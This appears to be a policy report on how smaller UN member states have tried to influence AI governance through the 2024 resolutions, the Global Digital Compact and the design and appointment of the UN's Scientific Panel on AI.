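# The United Nations as a venue where smaller states try to shape advanced AI

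## Why do smaller states take AI to the United Nations?

Since 2024, the members of the United Nations (UN) have adopted resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI), agreed a Global Digital Compact that partly deals with it, and set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI. Few of these countries build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and most of the companies that build it have their headquarters in the United States or China. In this report, "smaller states" means the other 191 UN members. They include small states such as Fiji and Malta, middle powers such as Brazil and India, and also France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which have permanent seats on the Security Council.

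AI computing power is as concentrated as the AI companies are. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. They show that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. The governments of those countries have little to bargain with when they deal directly with Washington, Beijing or a large developer, but each has a vote at the UN.

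### How the UN can act on AI

Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its population or wealth. The Assembly may discuss almost any international question, create subsidiary bodies and approve the UN's budget, according to the UN's *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. It cannot make law, so its resolutions on AI are recommendations that governments have no legal duty to follow.

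Most questions need a simple majority of the members who vote yes or no, so abstentions do not count. Recommendations on peace and security, elections to the main UN councils and budget questions need two thirds. A vote is called recorded when the secretariat notes how each country voted. Usually, though, diplomats negotiate a draft in informal meetings and adopt it by consensus, which at the UN means only that nobody asks for a vote. A country can join a consensus and still state its reservations. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, an undated guide for student simulations, says roughly 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass this way. It says this is because governments are most likely to act on a non-binding text if they have all agreed to it.

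Deciding by consensus gives a small delegation more influence than its single vote would. One formal objection blocks consensus, so a draft's sponsors often make concessions on wording to avoid one. But sponsors who lose patience can call a vote, win it and withdraw the concessions. Powerful governments can also block consensus, and some of them prefer it to voting because their vote counts no more than the smallest member's, according to the United Nations' *Action Phase*.

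The United States can therefore weaken a text on AI as readily as Fiji can. Outvoting it risks losing American cooperation, which a text on frontier AI needs more than almost any other country's. The Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly voted overwhelmingly to approve the panel in February 2026, despite strong US objections. The vote was enough to appoint the experts, but it could not oblige the United States to listen to them.

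Much of the drafting takes place in six Main Committees. The Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters, has information technology for sustainable development on its 2026 programme and sends its drafts to the full Assembly for adoption. On one such occasion, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee* page, the Assembly adopted 39 resolutions, eight by recorded vote and 31 without one, which is close to the four-fifths share above. The Assembly also takes up some items directly in plenary. Any draft that involves spending needs a cost estimate from the Secretary-General, and the budget committee must have a chance to comment. These extra steps apply to requests for computing centres or training money, but not to statements of principle.

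Developing countries usually negotiate these texts through the Group of 77 (G77), which bargains for its members on economic and development questions. 77 countries founded the group in 1964, and it now has 134 members. The chair speaks for the group and changes every year; Uruguay holds the position in 2026. If all 134 members voted the same way, they would carry any General Assembly resolution, even one that needed a two-thirds majority. The group also gives small missions a negotiating team they could not afford on their own.

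Speaking through the G77 makes smaller states' positions less precise. The group never votes internally, so its position on AI has to be one that all 134 member governments, from India to Vanuatu, can accept. That probably favours capacity building (help with computing power, data, skills and institutions) over rules for frontier models, on which members' interests diverge. The group also often speaks as "the Group of 77 and China", so a large share of the smaller states speak jointly with one of the two leading AI powers.

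Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can impose obligations on all 193 UN members in matters of peace and security, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains. But a substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. A binding resolution on frontier AI would therefore need the United States and China at least to abstain. Small states also have their own reasons to prefer the Assembly. Singapore's UN ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, told PassBlue in *Small Countries Are Crucial for the UN's Long-Term Survival* (2024) that the Assembly is "inclusive, universal and therefore legitimate in the eyes of the world", and that it had shown it could act when the Council was paralysed.

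### The complaint about exclusion

The best-known evidence that smaller states lack a say elsewhere comes from a group of experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), took seven initiatives from outside the UN and checked which UN members were party to each:

- the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich economies (2019)
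- the AI principles of the Group of 20 large economies (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the ministers' statement of the Group of Seven, or G7 (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024)

| Initiatives joined, out of seven | Number of UN members |
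|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

Seven states had joined all of the initiatives, 68 had joined some, and 118 had joined none. The last group included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one Eastern European state and none from the Western group. It also included nine of the top 60 AI nations, according to draft slides on the report at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

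The figure of seven is partly an artefact of including a G7 statement in the sample. No country outside the G7 could get a full score, and the seven countries are the G7's members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The figure of 118 is more reliable, but it is sometimes applied too broadly. Camelli and de Mooij, for instance, describe 118 countries as excluded from existing international AI governance initiatives in general, although the Advisory Body had left out regional efforts, the two Assembly resolutions of 2024 and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It also gave a country no credit for a signature by the European Union or the African Union. The count is a rough measure of influence, since a government that signs a finished declaration scores the same as one that wrote it.

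Members of the clubs can reasonably argue that small groups are quicker. Even Camelli and de Mooij, who want the UN to lead, grant that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. Several club texts also let others join later. The Advisory Body accepted that selectivity was understandable while governments were still experimenting, but replied that open invitations might not bring in enough countries fast enough, and that a few states and companies meanwhile made the decisions. Its stronger argument is its finding that the major initiatives gave little room to subjects that some regions care about most, including training data, access to computing power and AI in armed conflict. A country that signs late cannot add these subjects to a finished text.

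### What the Advisory Body proposed

The Body had 39 members from 33 countries, drawn from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, chaired it, and its members included Mira Murati, then of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. All served in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General chose them, and although states could nominate people, no state had a seat. Smaller countries thus had many of their nationals in the room and no vote there. The final text was a majority consensus, which no member had to endorse in every point. It made seven recommendations:

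1. An international scientific panel on AI, to publish a yearly survey of capabilities, opportunities and risks, along with shorter digests and warnings of new dangers.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, in which governments and other participants would compare rules and voluntarily report serious incidents.
3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and point out where new ones are missing.
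4. A capacity development network of UN-affiliated centres, to train officials and lend computing power and data to local researchers.
5. A global fund for AI, which would take money and contributions in kind from public and private sources and pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools.
6. A global AI data framework, with common principles on where training data comes from and model agreements for sharing it.
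7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, small and answerable to the Secretary-General, to support the other six.

States soon endorsed the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact. The fund comes closest to providing what poorer countries lack. The Body wanted to put "a floor under the AI divide", but said it could not guarantee computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get. Its example was a "relatively modest" fund for training small and medium-sized models, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. Money on that scale would help countries use AI but would not make any of them a frontier developer.

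The Body's terms of reference had also invited it to consider a new international agency, but it declined to recommend one. After its consultations, it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also doubted the most popular model for such an agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares civilian nuclear technology in return for guarantees against weapons use. Nuclear programmes need specific materials and expensive plants that are hard to hide, whereas AI capabilities spread across companies and countries, and their military uses are likely to be inexpensive and inconspicuous.

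The Body thought an agency might become necessary later if developers came close to uncontrollable systems, if someone deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner, or if there were signs of superintelligence. It conceded that AI moves so fast that a response could come too late if it waited for the threat to appear, and relied on the panel and the dialogue to monitor the risks. This answer is incomplete because scientists can report that a threshold is near, but any decision to act would lie with the same member states that did not want an agency in 2024. The Body's members knew they were open to criticism from both sides. They wrote that they had hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition" and had resolved to do both, but they chose feasibility on institutions with power over frontier developers.

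### Pooling diplomats

A vote is of limited use to a country that cannot staff the negotiations before it. The General Assembly's agenda grew from 120 items and sub-items in 1946 to 335 in 2016, according to figures cited by Vlcek in *Who cares about the UN General Assembly*. Many meetings run at the same time or late into the night. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, has run courses for small missions whose diplomats must choose which meetings to miss. In *Small States and the Multilateral System* (2024), the International Peace Institute recommends that small countries specialise. A small country can become the recognised expert on one issue, or offer to chair the talks, a role in which larger powers may find it less threatening.

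Countries can also share the work. Singapore and several other small states founded the Forum of Small States in New York in 1992 to pool their limited resources, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015). They set the population limit for members, "somewhat arbitrarily", at ten million. The Forum now has 108 members, more than half the UN, and Singapore still chairs it. Its members exchange information informally and do not bargain as a group, as the G77 does. In 2023, however, 55 of them formed a Small States Group to press middle positions in the polarised talks on the Pact for the Future, according to the *Small States* page of Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Pact was agreed in 2024 and has the Global Digital Compact as an annex.

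The Forum's main product on AI, the *AI Playbook for Small States*, appeared in September 2024, days after the Advisory Body's report. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, compiled it with Rwanda's technology ministry, and 24 other countries contributed, from Bhutan to Zambia. They describe the same shortages of money, data and skilled people, and home markets too small to give them a voice in how AI develops. They also worry that global talks on AI rules may overlook their circumstances, and they want to "amplify our collective voice". Most of the playbook, however, is about domestic policy. Estonia explains how it trains a tenth of its public employees each year, Malta how it teaches AI ethics in schools, and New Zealand how its privacy law applies to AI tools.

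The related one-week courses may matter more for diplomacy. Officials from over 25 countries have attended them since 2023, and one of the two programmes is open to ambassadors at the UN. The Playbook also includes an example of a small country with influence outside the UN. Slovakia presided over the adoption of the OECD's AI Principles in 2019 and over the working group that updated them in 2024. However, most members of the Forum, unlike Slovakia, do not belong to the OECD.

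### Five meanings of influence

It helps to distinguish five kinds of influence at the UN, because a smaller state can gain one and none of the others.

1. Putting a matter on the agenda: governments take up a subject that the leading AI powers would have left alone. Any member may submit a draft resolution, so this is the easiest kind to obtain.
2. Changing the wording of a text: a phrase enters, survives or disappears because smaller states insisted. Consensus gives them leverage here, and gives their opponents the same.
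3. Holding seats and appointments: their diplomats chair the talks, or their nationals sit on expert bodies. A national who serves in a personal capacity does not represent the government.
4. Obtaining money or computing power: funds, hardware access or training reach a country that lacked them. A paragraph that calls for such help does not count until someone pays.
5. Changing what the leading AI states and companies do: Washington, Beijing or a frontier developer alters a law, a safety test or the release of a model because of something that happened at the UN. No Assembly vote can compel this.

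## What did smaller states gain from the UN texts of 2024?

The General Assembly adopted three texts on AI in 2024: an American resolution in March, a Chinese one in July and the Global Digital Compact in September. All three passed by consensus, and none is legally binding. Smaller states gained many paragraphs about their needs and a commitment to create two new institutions, but no money and no rule aimed at frontier AI.

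### The American resolution

The United States and 54 other countries submitted the draft of resolution 78/265 on 11 March. The sponsors named in the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) include small states such as Cabo Verde, Fiji and the Maldives, and middle powers such as Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. India and Malta had joined by 14 March, according to the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2024). The text had 123 co-sponsors when the Assembly adopted it a week later, Lederer (2024) reported in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts*. China joined at the last minute, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

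In the resolution, the General Assembly resolves to bridge AI and other digital divides, and asks member states to help developing countries with infrastructure, skills, data, computing resources and finance. It calls on governments to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law. It also encourages 17 measures for trustworthy AI, including risk tests before a system's release, ways for users and outsiders to report flaws and incidents, and labels for AI-generated content.

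The US-led resolution leaves out military AI because the Biden administration preferred to discuss it separately, according to Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024). A group of civil society organisations welcomed the human rights paragraph in ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, but objected that a blanket military exemption conflicts with international law and that nobody had defined where it begins for systems with both civilian and military uses. They also complained that the paragraphs on the digital divide call for "stronger partnerships" but commit no funds.

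### The Chinese resolution

Resolution 78/311 had over 140 sponsors when the UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Most of its 15 operative paragraphs concern capacity building. The resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), encourages developed countries, and developing countries that can afford it, to train people, share knowledge and set up joint laboratories. It assigns only one specific task, which is for the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the challenges that developing countries face.

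This text also excludes military uses and has little on the risks of civilian AI. The first sponsors listed on the General Assembly draft included Nigeria, Pakistan, Qatar and Venezuela. Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were early sponsors of both resolutions, so they evidently saw no need to choose between the two powers.

| Subject | Resolution 78/265 (United States) | Resolution 78/311 (China) |
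|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Governments should stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | General duty to respect human rights and the UN Charter; no call to stop using any system |
| Safety | Tests before release, incident reports, risk management, content labels | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy"; no testing or reporting measures |
| Capacity building | Infrastructure, skills, data, computing resources, research funding | Training, joint laboratories, help with national AI strategies; no mention of computing resources |
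| Access to technology | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms" | Transfer "on mutually agreed terms"; equal opportunities, with respect for intellectual property |
| Trade restrictions | Recognises a need for collaboration to promote a "non-discriminatory business environment" | Calls on the international community to provide such an environment |

For a country without AI companies, the most important words in both texts are "on mutually agreed terms", which mean that whoever owns a technology may refuse to share it. Neither resolution entitles a developing country to chips, models or training.

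The clause on the business environment matters more to China. Ten days before the UN adopted China's resolution without a vote in July, the US Treasury proposed restricting American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment, ABC News reported. The United States had already accepted almost the same words in its own resolution, but only to recognise a need for collaboration. China's resolution uses them to make a demand that nobody can enforce.

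### What the two powers wanted

The United States needed the General Assembly because its earlier agreements on AI had left out most countries. The Biden administration went to the UN after being criticized for this, according to Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024). In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2024) presented the resolution as part of President Biden's effort to restore American leadership at the UN, and stressed that it addressed the priorities of many developing countries. Roll Call traced the resolution's principles to voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies in July 2023, and that had already shaped the G7's code of conduct. Smaller states thus gave worldwide endorsement to an approach that American companies and the G7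 had worked out, and received paragraphs on development in return.

China presented itself as the advocate of developing countries. Fu said it had acted because the AI gap between North and South was widening, and because it wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The resolution gives the UN a weaker role in AI than he suggested. It supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, but only an "important role" in AI capacity building.

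China and the United States each said they supported the other's resolution because it resembled their own. Fu called the two resolutions complementary and thanked the United States for its positive role in the talks. Nate Evans, a spokesman for the US mission, said the Chinese text fitted the vision that Washington had set out in March, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. Both governments probably also saw that opposition would offend the countries they were courting, while support required very little of them. BNN Bloomberg instead described two rivals competing to write the rules and to portray each other as a destabilising force.

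China kept seeking smaller states' support after July. It and Zambia hosted a meeting on AI capacity building for member states, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, and they went on to lead a Group of Friends on the same subject. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of governments that promotes a cause. This one gives its members regular contact with Chinese officials and a place to coordinate, but it cannot adopt decisions for the UN or require China to pay for anything.

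### The Global Digital Compact

The Compact covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online and data as well as AI. Sweden and Zambia chaired the negotiations. South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a policy brief from a think tank of developing countries, reports that developing countries wanted the UN at the centre of digital governance, while developed countries wanted companies and civil society to share the task and resisted new UN bodies. The talks were still deadlocked in the summer, when governments including China, Russia and the United States rejected a draft, according to Devex's *Who will control the internet?*. Russia tried to derail the process at the last minute, according to Komaitis's *A brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact* (2024), but the Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024.

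The Compact's section on AI commits governments to creating the Panel and the Dialogue, helping developing countries build capacity and promoting compatible technical standards. Military uses are again excluded. States had clashed over them, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact*. The UN General Assembly's later *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) repeats that the Compact applies only to "the non-military domain".

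The commitments shrank over successive published drafts. In April 2024 the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* included a Global Fund for AI with a target of 100 million dollars at its launch in 2025. Rev. 1 in May kept the amount, but Rev. 2 in June dropped it and kept only the fund, a change that Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* described as "lighter language". By July, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) had replaced the fund with an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". Supporters of the fund made a small gain in the adopted text, in which member states ask him to take the Advisory Body's proposal for a fund into account, though all contributions would be voluntary.

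The Panel and the Dialogue stayed in the text, but with fewer fixed duties. The April draft had the Panel report every six months and give early warnings if necessary. The June draft required a report once a year, and the July draft set no schedule. The drafts through June made the Dialogue annual, but the July draft did not. Over the same four drafts, the description of the UN's role in AI governance went from "central" to "vital", then "critical", and finally "important". The July draft also replaced governments' promise to support shared safety standards and risk management, the commitment most obviously relevant to frontier AI, with a promise to share best practices.

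One change favoured smaller states. The May draft called for the "full and equal participation of all countries" in AI governance. From June, the text referred to the full and equal representation of all countries, "especially developing countries".

### Which words came from smaller states?

The public record does not show what smaller states gained. American officials said they had spent 42 hours in negotiating sessions on the March resolution, produced several drafts and accepted input from 120 nations, according to an Associated Press story in Medicine Hat News (2024). They did not say which country had contributed which words. An official said the United States had "generally" included most of the edits suggested by Russia, China and Cuba, according to Data Center Knowledge. Russia and Cuba both count as smaller states here, but they are unusual because the Americans badly wanted consensus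 and these two, along with China, were the governments most likely to deny it. Ambassadors from the Bahamas, Morocco and Singapore appeared beside their American colleague after the adoption, which is evidence that they supported the resolution but not that they helped write it.

Even less is known about the Chinese text. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned four rounds of consultations in *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (China Daily, 2024).

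The Compact's drafts show what changed but not who asked for it, so crediting any single small state would be guesswork. The retreat on the fund and on new institutions matches what South Centre reports of the developed countries' position, and the return of the fund as an option matches the developing countries' demand for finance. Zambia, which sponsored both resolutions and co-chaired the Compact talks, made the clearest individual gain in 2024. A chair chooses what goes into the next draft, but has to produce a text that the strongest objectors will tolerate.

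### The seven recommendations in the Compact

The April draft already contained a panel, a dialogue, a fund and an office, five months before the Advisory Body published its final report. The Body had issued an interim report in December 2023, so the two processes overlapped. The table therefore compares their results but does not prove that one caused the other.

| Advisory Body's recommendation | Result | What the Compact contains |
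|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted | Commitment to create it; details left to later talks |
| Policy dialogue | Adopted | Commitment to start it; no twice-yearly schedule |
| Standards exchange | Dropped | A call on existing standards bodies to work together |
| Capacity development network | Weakened | Partnerships and use of existing UN programmes |
| Global fund | Deferred | A request for voluntary financing options |
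| Global data framework | Deferred | A working group on data governance in general |
| AI office | Weakened | A request for a proposal for a digital coordination office |

The proposal for an office met the strongest opposition of all, partly because governments feared the office would duplicate the work of the International Telecommunication Union, according to South Centre. The General Assembly agreed to it in December 2024, and it opened the next month as the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. But it is the renamed office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and it deals with much more than AI.

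### Cheap words or a mandate?

Sceptics can point out that the two powers gave up nothing. No mechanism exists to enforce any of the three texts, and Khaleej Times remarked in its report on the March resolution that few recent government initiatives on AI "carry teeth". The political commitment also looked weak within months. South Centre reports that in the Second Committee's negotiations in late 2024, governments were uncomfortable repeating language from the Compact that they had just adopted. Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact* also objected to the substance, arguing that a late draft relied on the same market-led approach that had failed to spread the gains of digital technology.

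Defenders of the texts point to what followed. The opening of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) shows that the Assembly based resolution 79/325 on the Compact. That resolution settled how the Panel and the Dialogue would work, and *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) called it a "timely and substantive step". A month later the Assembly's president opened the Dialogue, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025).

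The defenders have the better case on the Compact. Its promise to create UN bodies was non-binding, but it was enough to start work because the Assembly can create them on its own authority. The sceptics are more persuasive about the resolutions of March and July, which made no such promise and provided only agreed phrases for later negotiations and a request for one report.

The United States has since turned against part of what it helped start. In March 2024 its ambassador urged the Assembly to "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The United States backed the Chinese resolution in July and let the Compact pass in September. Even under President Trump, it let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025. By the February 2026 vote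 on the Panel's experts, it was openly opposed.

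## Who shaped the UN's scientific panel on AI, and how independent is it?

The Global Digital Compact committed governments to a scientific panel on AI but left its design to later talks. These ran from January to 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The main dispute was over how much say governments should have over the experts. Developing countries wanted governments to have a large say, while richer countries wanted them to have almost none, and the adopted text is closer to the richer countries' position.

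### Seven months of drafts

Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain steered the talks. Kenya negotiated for the G77. *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance* (Mwaniki, 2025) identifies Tony Oweke of the Kenyan mission in New York as Kenya's lead negotiator. Oweke has since moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and published his own account of the dispute.

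The chairs' first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed a panel of independent experts chosen on merit, through open nominations overseen by a selection committee. Two weeks later the Group of 77 (2025) "strongly" rejected the committee. The group wanted a plenary of government representatives at the top of the Panel, a bureau, or steering group, elected by member states, and working groups of independent scientists below. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes this aim more modestly, as a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. He writes that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

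The balance shifted over successive drafts. The first two rows of the table are based on two summaries by CADE, a civil society project on digital governance: *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

| Text (2025) | Who chooses the experts | Governments' link to the Panel |
|---|---|---|
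| Zero draft, 19 March | Secretary-General appoints 20 lead experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | None beyond the election |
| Rev. 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half named by the Secretary-General | A "Plenary on AI" meets twice a year and gives the Panel input |
| Rev. 2, 4 June | Secretary-General proposes a closed list, with "due consideration" to states' nominations; Assembly appoints | One hearing a year |
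| Rev. 3, 24 June | As before, but at most two experts per nationality | Up to two hearings a year |
| Rev. 4, 17 July | No mention of states' nominations; at most two per affiliation, no limit by nationality | As before |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | "Due consideration" restored; at most two per nationality or affiliation | As before |

The G77 came closest to its goal in May but lost both the plenary and the committee three weeks later. It then said it could not support the June draft, according to GPD's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). GPD, a digital rights organisation, disliked the same draft for the opposite reason, because it thought losing the independent committee had made the appointments more state-centric. Rahimi-Midani (2025) reports in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* that Iran went further than most, insisting that selection "must remain firmly under the authority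 of Member States". He adds that civil society, academics and companies were invited to only two sessions, for a couple of hours each.

On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) placed the fourth revision under a silence procedure until 1 p.m. the next day. Under this procedure, a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects by the deadline. The wording changed again before adoption, so a delegation probably objected. Both late changes to the selection rules suited smaller states. One brought back their nominations, and the other limited the United States and China to two experts each, which leaves at least 36 of the 40 seats for everyone else.

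Richer states thus got their way on the plenary and on the bureau, since the Panel's members elect their own leaders. Nominations ended in a compromise. The G77 got rid of the selection committee, but the committee's power went to the Secretary-General rather than to governments. The G77 also did not get the fellowships and quarterly digests it had requested. When the Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus in August, it warned that nobody should mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities, including participation in nominations. The European Union told the same meeting that it had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

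The two sides agreed on keeping both technology companies and the UN itself at a distance. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for mandates and shrinking donor money, and that lobby governments or interpret rules to suit themselves. The early drafts named three of them as the secretariat: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes that the June draft removed the names. Yet the same three bodies later reviewed the candidates for the Panel.

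### What the Panel may do

The UN General Assembly gave the panel's 40 members three-year terms and barred UN employees from serving. The members serve in a personal capacity and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must continue to disclose them while they serve.

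The Panel reviews existing research and does not test AI systems itself. It must give governments one summary report a year, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its mandate covers the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but not military AI. GPD warned that this limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, later interpreted the limit more narrowly, telling governments that the Panel would not examine military applications but could examine cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists.

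Governments keep one strong power over the Panel, the right to reconsider its terms of reference. They may do so during the review of the Compact, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

### Without governments' approval

The G77 had precedents for its plenary in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. In both, a plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure. Governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Oweke says that an assessment cycle takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES, and that climate politics have made IPCC approval increasingly difficult.

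The AI Panel published its first findings less than five months after the Assembly appointed it. That speed matters to countries that cannot study frontier models themselves. It also matters to them that the findings did not go through an approval session, where large delegations can contest a text sentence by sentence and small missions struggle to attend. Without such a session, neither the United States nor China could delete an inconvenient finding.

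The drawback is that no government has endorsed the findings either. A state that has approved a summary finds it awkward to dispute the science afterwards, and the United States has approved nothing. Smaller states also cannot decide what the Panel studies. They can only ask, in hearings such as the one on 19 June 2026, recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Thirty-five speakers took the floor, and the United States was not among them. Countries speaking only for themselves had three minutes each, and an automatic cut-off stopped Algeria while it was asking its questions.

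The G77 asked what recommendations the Panel was considering on access to technology, finance and intellectual property. Bengio replied that the Panel would make none, because recommendations would quickly politicise it. Some G77 members were content with that. India, for example, had aligned itself with the group's statement but wanted the Panel to avoid "policy prescription" and to give opportunities as much attention as risks.

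### The vote of February 2026

Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 nominees for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates. On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the list, and the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 members did not vote, so about three fifths of the UN's members voted for the list.

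Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that anyone had called a vote, but Paraguay and Tunisia both belong to the group. US allies in Europe and Asia voted yes alongside China and Russia.

Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, argued that the Panel far exceeded the UN's authority and expertise, the Associated Press reported. She said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the experts. The charge of overreach is weak because the Panel may not prescribe anything. As for authoritarian influence, the Panel has two Chinese members, one Russian and one Iranian, who cannot outvote or veto the other 36.

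Her complaint about selection is stronger, because UN officials screened the candidates and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole. A selection committee of the kind the G77 rejected in March 2025 might have addressed it.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian expert. Its delegate said that he kept close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. There was no separate vote on each person, so Ukraine could reflect its objection in the vote only by withholding support from all 40 experts.

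### Who sits on the Panel

The members come from 33 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Based on nationalities given by the Associated Press, by IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* and in the June hearing, at least ten members come from the UN's Western group, nine from the Asia-Pacific group, six from the African group, four from the Latin American and Caribbean group, and three from the Eastern European group. The Western group has about 15 per cent of the UN's members but at least a quarter of the Panel's seats. Even so, Latvia, Senegal, Uganda and Saint Kitts and Nevis each have a national on the Panel, which few other international bodies on AI could match.

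The members work in universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as a professor at the Université de Montréal and co-president of LawZero. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Both American members are academics. One of the two Chinese members is a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the other belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

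Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joelle Barral, a French research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian scientist at Microsoft. Neither counts towards the American quota. The nationality limit therefore restricts the US government's potential influence more than that of American companies, each of which is allowed two employees on the Panel.

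### The first findings

The Panel formed seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to human rights and child safety. It met in Madrid in April and finished its preliminary report for release on 1 July. Ressa said the members had roughly a month to argue over all of it. Their central warning, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. They also describe a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

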